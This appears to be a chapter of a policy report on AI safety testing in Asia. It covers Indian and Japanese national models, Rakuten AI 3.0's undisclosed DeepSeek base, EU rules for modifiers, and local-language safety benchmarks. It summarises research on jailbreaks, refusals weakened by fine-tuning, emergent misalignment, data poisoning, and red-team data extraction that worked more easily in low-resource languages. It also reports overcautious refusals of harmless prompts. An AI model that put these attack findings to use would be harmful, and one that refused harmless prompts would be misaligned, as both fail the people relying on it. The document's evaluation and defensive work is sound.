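For *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) searched in August 2026 for public test results from Indian developers. Agarwal is a senior official at India's national identity authority. They found scores for Krutrim-2 on general knowledge, coding, and the understanding of Indian languages and culture. Their survey deliberately left out safety, so it does not show whether Krutrim tested its model for harmful answers.

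In May 2026, Krutrim also moved away from building its own language models and chips to sell cloud computing and AI tools to companies, according to Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026). A developer that no longer builds large models has little reason to write a policy on future dangerous capabilities. As a cloud provider, it faces other questions, such as which models to host and what to do when a customer misuses one. Krutrim-2 remains an unresolved concern, because users may find new faults in it after the company has shifted its focus.

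BharatGen, the public consortium, reports a different set of results for its Param2 model, which has about 17 billion parameters, about 2.4 billion of them active. Agarwal and Jain list tests of Indian culture, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, several of them in Hindi. These tests are useful to anyone choosing a model for an Indian school or government office, but questions about festivals or history do not measure whether the model repeats caste stereotypes or explains how to commit fraud.

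IndicParam, a benchmark that covers both Param2 and Sarvam 30B, has contributors from BharatGen. Agarwal and Jain therefore advise against treating it as a purely third-party test.

Other developers with state support have published even less. The IndiaAI Mission had selected 12 organisations to build models, including Sarvam and BharatGen. Agarwal and Jain found broad results only for Sarvam. They found one score for Gnani AI, 37.99% on a test of how well a model calls software functions, and none for Soket. Several of the 12 had not yet released a model, which may partly explain the lack of results.

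No Indian developer in the survey reported a score on any of four cybersecurity benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain do not treat this as evidence that Indian models lack the skill, and the same caution applies to safety. Sarvam 105B trailed the best frontier models on shared tests, scoring 49.5 against 91.2 on BrowseComp, which measures difficult web research. This gap makes extremely dangerous capabilities less likely, but a developer would need to test for them to rule them out.

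### Infosys

Infosys builds and runs AI systems for business clients, many of them abroad. Infosys's Hiroshima report (2025), published on 29 December, describes a system for managing risk. The description is far longer than Sarvam's paragraph on safety training. Another copy, dated 8 January 2026, contains the same answers. Infosys has since reported again under version 2.0.

Infosys sorts AI systems into four risk levels: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. It bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and safety, and places strict obligations on high-risk ones. Limited-risk systems must at least tell users that they are dealing with AI. The scheme closely resembles the EU's AI Act, which Infosys cites. Like the Japanese companies' schemes, it classifies uses of AI rather than model capabilities. Infosys's report gives no example of a prohibited use.

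Infosys requires a risk assessment for every project. Before a system goes live, the company red-teams it both manually and with automated tools, then adds the results to a register of risks that staff must address. A central Responsible AI Office records incidents and investigates their causes. Outside auditors periodically check the company's procedures against ISO/IEC 42001, which provides independent evidence for this part of its account.

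The report is much less informative about disclosure. Infosys shares the results of risk evaluations according to its contracts with clients, and reports incidents publicly only when the law or a contract requires it. Asked whether it is transparent in any other way, it answered "Yes, subject to client contractual agreements and project requirements." The report shows that Infosys has a process, but it includes no test scores, does not identify anyone who can stop a release, and does not say whether the process has ever changed a product.

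Even so, a report like this has commercial value. A European bank that hires Infosys may have to show its regulators that it chose a careful supplier, and it can file a public report in a format that G7 governments support as evidence. Infosys can use the same answers with many clients. At the launch of a study of the framework in January 2026, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution described such reporting as a credible way to demonstrate responsible practice (Brookings, 2026). Customers in regulated industries tend to ask for documents, and The Asia Group describes a partnership in which Infosys will use Anthropic's Claude models in those industries, starting with telecommunications.

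Sarvam and BharatGen have fewer customers who would ask for safety evidence. The Indian government supplies much of their support, and many of their intended users are members of the public. However, Sarvam has partnerships with foreign companies such as Bosch and Qualcomm. If those partners began to demand safety evidence, Sarvam would have much the same reason to report as Infosys does. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is inferred from the companies' incentives, not based on any statement from Sarvam or BharatGen about why they have not reported.

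### Guidelines and public funding

The government has chosen not to create those demands through regulation. On 5 November 2025 the electronics and IT ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, presented as a framework for safe and inclusive adoption. The Guidelines set out principles and leave enforcement to existing laws and sector regulators. In a December release, the Bureau (2025) confirmed that the Guidelines create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies, but maintained that they do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI.

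A bank regulator can use its existing powers to deal with a biased lending system. It is less clear which regulator would act if people used a downloadable general-purpose model to commit fraud, because the model's developer may not belong to any regulated sector.

India also has an AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 as a network of research institutions. Because the institute is a research body and not a regulator, it needs developers' cooperation to test models that are not open-weight. It could test Sarvam's downloadable models in Indian languages and publish the scores without that cooperation or a new law.

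The government has more direct influence through the IndiaAI Mission. The programme has made more than 38,000 GPUs available at subsidised prices, according to the Press Information Bureau. In its 2025 call for proposals, it favoured models that used Indian data and suited India's languages and society, as Agarwal and Jain note. Neither account mentions a requirement to publish safety tests, although individual funding agreements could contain one.

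Officials describe this approach as "deployment-first". They want to bring AI to farms, clinics and schools and to keep a handful of companies from controlling it. The summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), likewise says that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singh argues that spreading AI and using it for development are no less important than safety.

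There is a good case for this view. Someone who cannot use an English-language health service may gain a great deal from an imperfect assistant in Odia, and delay harms that person. Many of the likely harms, such as bad medical advice or caste prejudice, are also local and can occur without a frontier model.

Local harms are a reason to publish more test results. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports how the developers of Evon v3.3 tested it on 5,965 examples in 12 Indian languages. The model scored 85.62 on harmful instructions but only 70.26 on gender and caste discrimination. The developers also found that it had become more likely to commit to an answer, which led to more stereotypes when a question did not contain enough information. They warned that the scores do not guarantee safe use. Although the developers tested their own model, a school or government office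 can learn from the results which specific weakness to check before using it.

Agarwal and Jain propose that, as a condition of substantial state support, developers should have to report results on a fixed set of benchmarks, disclose how they ran the tests, and repeat them when a model changes. Independent evaluators would run at least some of the tests, and officials would regularly review the set of benchmarks. The proposal mainly concerns capability, but they want a broader national system to cover safety too. The public has a strong claim to know how these models behave because it has paid for part of them.

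A test requirement could force a small team to choose between testing a model and improving it, and it makes little sense before there is a model to test. A fixed set of questions could also lead developers to train their models for the test. The government could meet most of these objections by applying the requirement only at release, paying for the tests along with the GPUs, and keeping some of the questions secret. It would also have to fund new tests in the languages that have none, or the requirement would mostly produce more scores in English and Hindi.

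## Who is responsible when a national model is built on a foreign one

On 17 March 2026 Rakuten released the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0, which it presented as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The Japanese government had paid part of the training cost. Within a day, users found signs that the model was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model that Rakuten had not mentioned. If Rakuten AI 3.0 gives someone a dangerous answer, the fault could lie in DeepSeek's original training, in Rakuten's changes, or in how another company used the model.

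### Rakuten AI 3.0

The government chose Rakuten for the third round of its GENIAC programme in July 2025. Rakuten (2025) said work would start in August and was meant to lead to personalised AI agents. The project summary from the funding agency NEDO describes a language model built around "Factorization Memory", a technique for handling long inputs efficiently. Rakuten planned to train the model on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens of selected open text. It would publish the weights, architecture and evaluation methods, but keep the training data and code private.

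When Rakuten (2025) unveiled the model that December, it described a mixture of experts in which each token passes through eight specialised experts and one shared expert, and three layers have no experts. DeepSeek had published the same layout for V3 a year earlier. Rakuten did not mention Factorization Memory, and it credited "the best models from the open source community" without naming any. In the March announcement, Rakuten (2026) shortened this to "the best from the open source community".

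The evidence that Rakuten AI 3.0 was built on a Chinese model came from Rakuten's own files. *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media, reports that the configuration file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3" and that the number and size of the layers matched DeepSeek's. The cryptocurrency site Coinlive also reports the "deepseek_v3" entry. Rakuten had released the model under a licence it chose itself, Apache 2.0, without DeepSeek's copyright notice. After complaints, it added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

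King of Computer Media calls the model a rebranded DeepSeek V3, which is more than the evidence shows. A configuration file describes a model's design, and a company could train new weights with the same design. The copyright notice is better evidence that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights, but it does not show how much Rakuten trained them afterwards. The file also does not show which DeepSeek model Rakuten started from, because DeepSeek used this design for several, including later versions of V3 and the reasoning model R1. These models had different safety training, so a safety result for one may be wrong for another.

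Rakuten had made no public statement about the discovery when King of Computer Media wrote about it. In May, Hiroshi Mikitani, who runs Rakuten, defended the general approach in a paper for a government council on digital policy. He argued that Japan would fall behind if it tried to build everything at home, and that domestic AI based on global open models could still save it from becoming an "AI colony". He wrote that the state should keep funding such models and use them itself, provided they raise no economic security or cybersecurity problems. He did not mention DeepSeek or Rakuten AI 3.0 in the paper. Officials could apply Mikitani's condition only if developers told them which model they had started from.

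The economy ministry had praised the model before the discovery. In Rakuten's December announcement, Takuya Watanabe, director of the ministry's AI industry strategy office, welcomed the model and said he looked forward to seeing Rakuten's achievement help "lead Japan's AI industry".

Using a foreign base does not seem to have broken the programme's rules. NEDO's summaries for the same round include a company that planned to fine-tune Wan 2.1, a Chinese video model, and the Nomura Research Institute, which planned to adapt several open language models for finance. Rakuten had also disclosed a foreign base before. The description of RakutenAI-7B hosted by NVIDIA lists the French model Mistral-7B-v0.1 as its base. Several competing models in Rakuten's December comparison include their foreign base in their names, such as ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese and Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B.

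### What Rakuten disclosed about safety

Rakuten's March announcement covers tests of Japanese culture and history, graduate-level reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, but no safety tests. In the model card, Rakuten (2026) warns that the model may produce "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs" and tells users to ensure appropriate safeguards are in place. The card does not name a base model or describe how the model behaves without those safeguards. Rakuten may have tested the model's safety privately, since its 2025 Hiroshima report described safety checks before release.

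Rakuten's December comparison also left out DeepSeek V3. On a Japanese conversation test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8.67 and Rakuten AI 3.0 scored 8.88, but readers could not see how much of that 8.88 Rakuten's own training had added or how that training had affected safety.

Japanese officials had already raised a separate concern about DeepSeek, data protection. In February 2025 Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, said that public officials should avoid it or be cautious until that concern was resolved, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Partnered with OpenAI"... Japan's Dilemma in the Anti-Deepfake Alliance*. The concern applies mainly to DeepSeek's own service, which stores users' data in China. Rakuten largely deals with it by running its model in an isolated cloud and keeping the data there, but moving a model to a Japanese server does not change its answers.

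A developer that controls its new training data still has no control over the data used to train the foreign model. In October 2025 Rakuten's Saito and Hirate saw no great risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model to respond in a chosen way, because they reasoned that Rakuten's development process gave attackers no opening to do this. Their reasoning covers only the data that Rakuten handles. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek trained the pretrained version of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and scored zero for disclosing how it crawled the web for data. There is no sign that anyone poisoned DeepSeek's data, but Rakuten could not rule that out by checking its own data.

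### Other models with foreign bases

Other regional developers name their base models more openly. Sarvam AI states in the model card for its 2025 model Sarvam-M that it is based on Mistral Small 3.1, a French model with 24 billion parameters. AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and includes the base in the name, as in Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B. The Russian online bank T-Bank names the Qwen 3 family as the base of its model T-pro 2.0.

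Sakana AI built TinySwallow-1.5B from two foreign models. It trained a small Qwen 2.5 model to imitate a much larger one, a process called distillation. For an earlier model, EvoLLM-JP, Sakana merged the weights of a Japanese model with those of two mathematics models. Each of the three could have contributed a weakness, and merging them could have created a new one.

Naming the base model does not settle who makes the new model safe. In its model cards for several versions of SEA-LION, AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned them for safety and that developers and users should do this themselves. T-Bank likewise makes users responsible for any further training and oversight its model needs. These warnings are more useful than none, but AI Singapore, a publicly funded programme, and T-Bank, a large bank, still leave the main safety work to whoever downloads the model, as Rakuten does.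 That could be a school or a three-person start-up.

### What a derived model inherits

Further training tends to preserve knowledge that the new examples do not affect. A derived model therefore keeps most of the base model's knowledge of chemistry or computer security, even if the new developer trained it only on Japanese business documents. Improving the model's Japanese could also make that knowledge easier for Japanese speakers to use, both for repairing networks and for attacking them.

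Refusals are less predictable because they depend on whether the developer starts from a pretrained version or from a chat version, which has usually been trained to refuse some requests. Sarvam built Sarvam-M from the pretrained version of Mistral Small, so Sarvam-M's high rate of harmful answers in the Indian-language tests by Mondal and colleagues is poor evidence about the safety training of Mistral's own chat model.

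A derived model can also inherit weaknesses. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Rakuten AI 3.0 seems to be related to R1, which DeepSeek also built from V3. The two models had different training afterwards, so the 94% figure cannot be applied to Rakuten's model, but it is a good reason to run the same test on it.

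Political slant can persist too, though a developer can change it. The American search company Perplexity trained a version of R1 in early 2025 to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided. Rakuten's published benchmarks do not show whether its own training changed DeepSeek's answers on Taiwan or the Senkaku Islands.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the new training data contains nothing harmful, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned chat models on ordinary sets of instructions and answers, sent them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, a widely used set of about 52,000 examples, raised its rate of seriously harmful answers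 from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, another ordinary dataset, the rate rose from 0.6% to 18.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from around 5% to over 30% with either dataset.

These models are old, and the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Researchers have since mostly studied why the damage occurs and how to prevent it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers, a shallow change that ordinary fine-tuning can easily disturb. When the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could alter the opening tokens, the models kept more of their refusals.

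Some of the damage may come from careless settings. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama models on harmless datasets with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. The study counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, a crude measure that can misjudge an answer. Even so, the result is encouraging for small developers because choosing better settings takes few extra resources.

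Another defence that takes little work is to mix safety examples into the new training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a few hundred examples, about 3% of the training set, made models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, so a developer who uses this defence also has to test for needless refusals.

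Tests of refusals can miss other changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for harming people, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect. The model trained on flawed code still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a developer with a faulty dataset could pass a refusal test and release a badly behaved model.

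Developers of base models can provide a more lasting defence by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted learning the material through up to 300 million tokens of further training on it, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They were also far smaller than DeepSeek V3, and filtering is harder for subjects like computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

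### Who could answer for harm

DeepSeek chose the original training data, so it had the best chance to limit the knowledge in Rakuten AI 3.0. This is part of the argument for applying capability thresholds to developers of base models. But DeepSeek cannot test every model that others make from its weights, and it would be unfair to blame it if another company's training removed a model's refusals.

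Rakuten is better placed to detect such a change because it has both the original and the modified model. It also put its own name on the modified model. Rakuten had begun using the model internally by December 2025, so it is also the deployer for its own services, where it can add guardrails and watch for misuse.

Another company that deploys the downloaded model knows its own users best, and should answer for putting a general model to a risky use. A clinic, for example, should not rely on an untested chatbot for doses, whoever trained it. But it is hard to choose suitable guardrails without knowing where a model fails, and Rakuten's warning leaves that choice to deployers without giving them the test results they need. Open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 also disclaim liability, which can leave a deployer with little recourse against the developers. These disclaimers do not bind an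 injured person who never accepted the licence.

The Japanese government can hardly be blamed for a particular answer, since it did not train or release the model, but it did decide what to ask for in return for public money. NEDO's project summaries have headings for the planned work, the model, its practical use and the results to be published, but none for safety. One project, a model to assist surgeons, includes a safety assessment in line with medical AI rules. For a general model like Rakuten's, the target in the summary is to match or beat leading open models on benchmarks.

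### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. This rule can affect Japanese or Indian developers because the guidelines count offering a model for download from a public repository as placing it on the European market.

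DeepSeek V3 works as an example because its size and token count are public. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the original training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose a company trains it on another 500 billion tokens, a large amount for a derived model. This adds

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about 3.4% of the original. The company would be far below the line and would not become a provider of the model, though it could still have duties for products it builds with it.

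Both calculations use the same number of active parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek V3, the line is at about 4.9 trillion tokens, which happens to fall within the 4 to 5 trillion that Rakuten had planned for its GENIAC model. Training DeepSeek's weights on that much text would have taken between 27% and 34% of the original compute, so Rakuten could have landed on either side of the line. Rakuten has not published how many tokens it used for Rakuten AI 3.0, and the plan may have been for a quite different model.

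If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold for most models at one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The same run of 500 billion tokens would use more than three times that amount. A modifier's legal position can therefore depend on how much the base developer discloses.

A modifier that crosses the line takes on duties only for its modification, mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. The Act requires safety evaluations only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek V3 used about a third of that. Rakuten could therefore have crossed the line without having to run any safety tests under these rules, unless the Commission designated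 its model as having systemic risk.

### Is compute a sensible test?

Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against records of chips and hours. The rule also spares a university that adapts a model for one language from duties written for large developers. A modifier that uses a third of the original compute has probably given the model substantial new abilities, so it makes sense to treat the modifier as a developer in its own right.

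For safety, however, the one-third line is much too high. The 52,000 short examples in Alpaca might contain about 10 million tokens, and the line for a model like DeepSeek V3 is nearly 500,000 times higher. A fine-tuning run of that size raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers about fiftyfold, yet it would be too small to notice in a compute budget. Merging models, as Sakana did for EvoLLM-JP, can involve no further training. The rule may also burden a company that uses a lot of compute to make a model safer.

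European product liability law has a test that fits this problem better. A new directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as its manufacturer. A change can count as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen. A small fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals might meet this test. But a court would usually apply the test after someone had been hurt, and a modifier that never compared the modified model with the original might not know it had increased the risk. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

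The two tests could be combined. The amount of compute used could determine who has to produce full documentation, while any company that releases a modified model could have a much smaller duty to check whether its changes made the model less safe.

### A realistic minimum for modifiers

A developer that modifies another model should start by naming that model, including the exact version and whether it was a pretrained or chat model. This takes one line in a model card. It lets users look up known weaknesses and lets a government apply conditions like the one Mikitani proposed.

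It should then run the same safety tests on the base and the finished model, in the languages its users speak and in the base's main languages. The tests should cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, needless refusals and politically sensitive questions. Singapore's Starter Kit already suggests the base model as one comparison. If the base is a pretrained version, its developer's chat version is a useful second one.

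Readers learn more from the differences on each prompt than from two overall scores. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 prompts and the derived model to 50. The net increase of 30 could consist of 38 prompts on which the model became worse and 8 on which it improved. If the training had made no real difference, about 23 of the 46 changes should have gone in each direction, with a standard deviation of √46/2 ≈ 3.4. A count of 38 is more than four standard deviations above that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The developer could then read the 38 answers and might find that most concern one subject, such as self-harm or fraud.

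Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety results varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so one round of tests is not enough. A modifier should at least repeat the tests on the version it releases and after any retraining. Running a few thousand prompts costs very little compared with training a model with 671 billion parameters. These tests would not rule out rare failures or a backdoor, but they would catch a large drop in refusals.

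The Japanese government could require developers to name the base model and provide a before-and-after safety comparison without a new law, by making both conditions of purchase. The Digital Agency defines the "domestic foundation models" in its trial as models developed in Japan, and includes a derivative of Meta's Llama, so a foreign base doesn't disqualify a model. Its *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) sets out a plan to evaluate the models until March 2027, publish a summary of the results this winter, and buy the best ones from the 2027 financial year.

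## What safety tests in local languages have found

A developer needs test questions in its users' languages before it can compare a derived model with the base model in those languages. Translating an English test is the cheapest way to get them, but harms differ between countries, and so do the words people use for them.

Slang is one difficulty. Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, which blends English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. A Singlish speaker who talks of wanting to "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) is usually just frustrated, but *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that most guardrails flag the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. Translation models can also tone down abusive text, so a translated test may contain milder insults than people actually write.

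Other harms depend on local crime, law or social divisions. In Japan, a chatbot should not help someone find *yami-baito*, shady part-time jobs that can draw people into crime. An American test of prejudice is unlikely to include a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) mentions a copyright question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that no longer worked under Canadian law because the copyright there expired in 2016.

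### How Japan's AnswerCarefully works

AnswerCarefully is a set of Japanese questions that a chatbot should answer with care, each with a reference answer. NII made most of the current version. RIKEN, another state research institute, worked on the first version with the company Citadel AI. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1,800 questions.

NII took its categories from Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset. They cover five areas: discrimination and offensive content, leaks of private or confidential information, malicious use, misinformation, and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. These areas divide into 12 types of harm and 56 specific harms. The questions include how to invest 5 million yen and a marriage proposal to the chatbot.

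GPT-4 generated the questions in Do-Not-Answer, and many sound unnatural. For its own test, NII hired people to write the questions and reference answers. Members of the LLM-jp research consortium also contributed questions to the first version, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). NII did not ask the writers for specifically Japanese content, but 27% of what they wrote contained some. A translated English test would probably have missed much of it.

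The reference answers do more than refuse. The answer about the 5 million yen lists common types of investment, explains that the right choice depends on the person, and recommends consulting an expert. On contested subjects, the answers present several views without taking a side.

NII set aside 1,464 questions for training and 336 for testing, with six test questions for each specific harm. Developers can train a model to imitate the reference answers, and graders can compare them with the model's answers in testing. GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 0.51 with the average human grade without the reference answers and 0.67 with them. The human graders' correlations with one another were between 0.67 and 0.70, so with the reference answers GPT-4 was nearly as consistent with people as they were with each other.

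Suzuki and colleagues trained a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data, with and without AnswerCarefully. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant a safety violation and 4 and 5 meant an acceptable answer. Without AnswerCarefully, 44.5% of the answers were violations. Adding one copy of the training questions cut this to 27.4%, and adding 16 copies cut it to 15.3%. The share of acceptable answers rose from 43.6% to 71.9%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything. Its score on a general test of usefulness did not fall.

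This is a large effect for a small dataset. But the training and test questions come from the same collection, so the test measures how well the model learned to handle familiar kinds of questions. The questions are also straightforward, with no jailbreaks, and the best version still gave harmful answers to about one in seven of them.

In August 2024, human graders scored 12 models then in use in Japan on the first version's 183 test questions. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models from LLM-jp, CyberAgent and ELYZA. Results varied greatly, so the test could distinguish safer models from less safe ones. The questions may be much easier for newer models, and Suzuki and colleagues expect to keep updating them.

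### Tests by companies and model developers

AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, built a test for Southeast Asia with Google and the Thai institute VISTEC. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 21,640 samples, which are in English and seven regional languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Some samples are machine translations of English test items, edited by native speakers. Native speakers wrote the others about 1,338 local topics, such as festivals and public figures. The hardest of these are requests for content that promotes things people should not do in a particular country.

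The researchers used these samples to test guardrails and general models acting as guardrails. Both had to recognise harmful prompts and answers, so the scores do not measure how a chatbot would reply. By contrast, *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes an older regional test, SEALS, as Google Translate output that no human checked.

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), two employees of the American software company Oracle, describe a safety test they built for Indian languages. It has 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, a quarter of them harmless. Native speakers translated each prompt into 12 languages, for 6,000 in all. Companies promised in New Delhi to develop this kind of test, but none of the ten models in the study came from India.

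Grok-3, from the American company xAI, gave unsafe answers about 1% of the time, while the small, old models Qwen 1.5 and Mistral 7B did so nearly half the time. Mistral 7B also refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, so a model can be both unsafe and overcautious in the same language.

### Tests by universities and governments

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design built RabakBench, another test of guardrails. It has 5,364 texts, made up of 1,341 in Singlish and a Chinese, Malay and Tamil version of each. Chua and colleagues started with comments from local web forums, rewrote some as requests to a chatbot, and used language models to generate further texts that existing guardrails misjudged. They then labelled each text for six kinds of harm by combining the votes of three language models.

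The researchers scored 13 guardrails by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The open guardrail WildGuard scored 78.9 in Singlish but 2.3 in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail scored 66.5 in Singlish but less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil. Two newer guardrails, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, averaged about 82 and did reasonably well in all four languages.

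The scores need some care, because 76.6% of the texts are harmful. A guardrail that flagged everything would catch every harmful text, and 76.6% of its alarms would be correct, so its F1 score would be

2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) ≈ 0.87,

or 87 out of 100. That is higher than the average of any guardrail in the study. A high score on RabakBench therefore does not prove that a guardrail can tell a threat from a joke. The comparison is also slightly unfair to four of the 13 guardrails, including Amazon's and OpenAI's older one, because the researchers had used them to find some of the difficult texts.

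A team led from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built Qorǵau, a safety dataset for Kazakhstan, where many people speak both Kazakh and Russian. The team (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) found notable differences in safety among multilingual models and models made for particular languages. They argue that countries like Kazakhstan need their own safety datasets.

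*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains 5,717 prompts written in Kazakh in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused only 28.2% of them overall, with rates ranging from 5.5% to 53.8% by category. This is worrying for some subjects, but refusal is not always the safest reply, since a teenager who asks about self-harm may need a careful answer more than a refusal.

Singapore's IMDA has organised two regional red-teaming exercises. The first, in late 2024, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 people later took part online. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they tested SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama 3.1 for cultural bias, in English and in a regional language.

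The participants were told to write as ordinary users would. One asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local racial stereotypes. An English-speaking tester from another country might not have noticed the stereotypes.

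In the second exercise, in January 2026, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret data from simulated applications that ran on SEA-LION v4 or Google's Gemma 3 (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). Each participant attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language.

The international network of AI safety institutes has also run joint tests. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, lists a first test of Llama 3.1 that used questions on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. In the second, which Vij and colleagues describe, institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested the safety of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with up to about 700 prompts in each. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and 48 of them came from AnswerCarefully.

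### How much worse are the results than in English?

Four of these projects compared English directly with other languages. For the two IMDA exercises, a higher figure in the table is worse because it means more attempts succeeded.

| Test | Builder | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasawong and colleagues, translated prompts | Developers and a Thai institute | Guardrails' average score for spotting harm | Baseline | 5.7 points lower |
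| Vij and colleagues | Governments | Acceptable answers | Baseline | Up to about 10–15 points lower |
| IMDA, 2024 exercise | Government | Submitted answers that annotators accepted as biased | 49.2% | 67.2% |
| IMDA, 2026 exercise: hiding the intent of a request | Government | Successful attempts | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| IMDA, 2026 exercise: unusual forms of text | Government | Successful attempts | 21.6% | 52.5% |
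| IMDA, 2026 exercise: social and cultural pressure | Government | Successful attempts | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| IMDA, 2026 exercise: misleading context | Government | Successful attempts | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Most results are worse outside English, but the gap varies a lot. The joint test is probably the best evidence about chatbots, because people graded the answers and the prompts were nearly the same in each language. It found a moderate gap overall and a larger one for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

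The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. In Kiswahili, the gap reached 31 percentage points in one category. A school in Kenya would gain more from choosing the better model than from asking questions in English.

For IMDA's 2024 figures, participants submitted only the answers they thought were biased, and annotators then accepted or rejected them, so the figures are not failure rates. IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers while annotators from each country graded the others, so some of the gap could come from different standards. IMDA acknowledges that people may also be better at finding bias in their own language.

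An example from the 2026 exercise suggests a much larger gap. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract data from an application in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer with a simple question. This is one person's experience, and solving the task in one language could have made it easier in the other.

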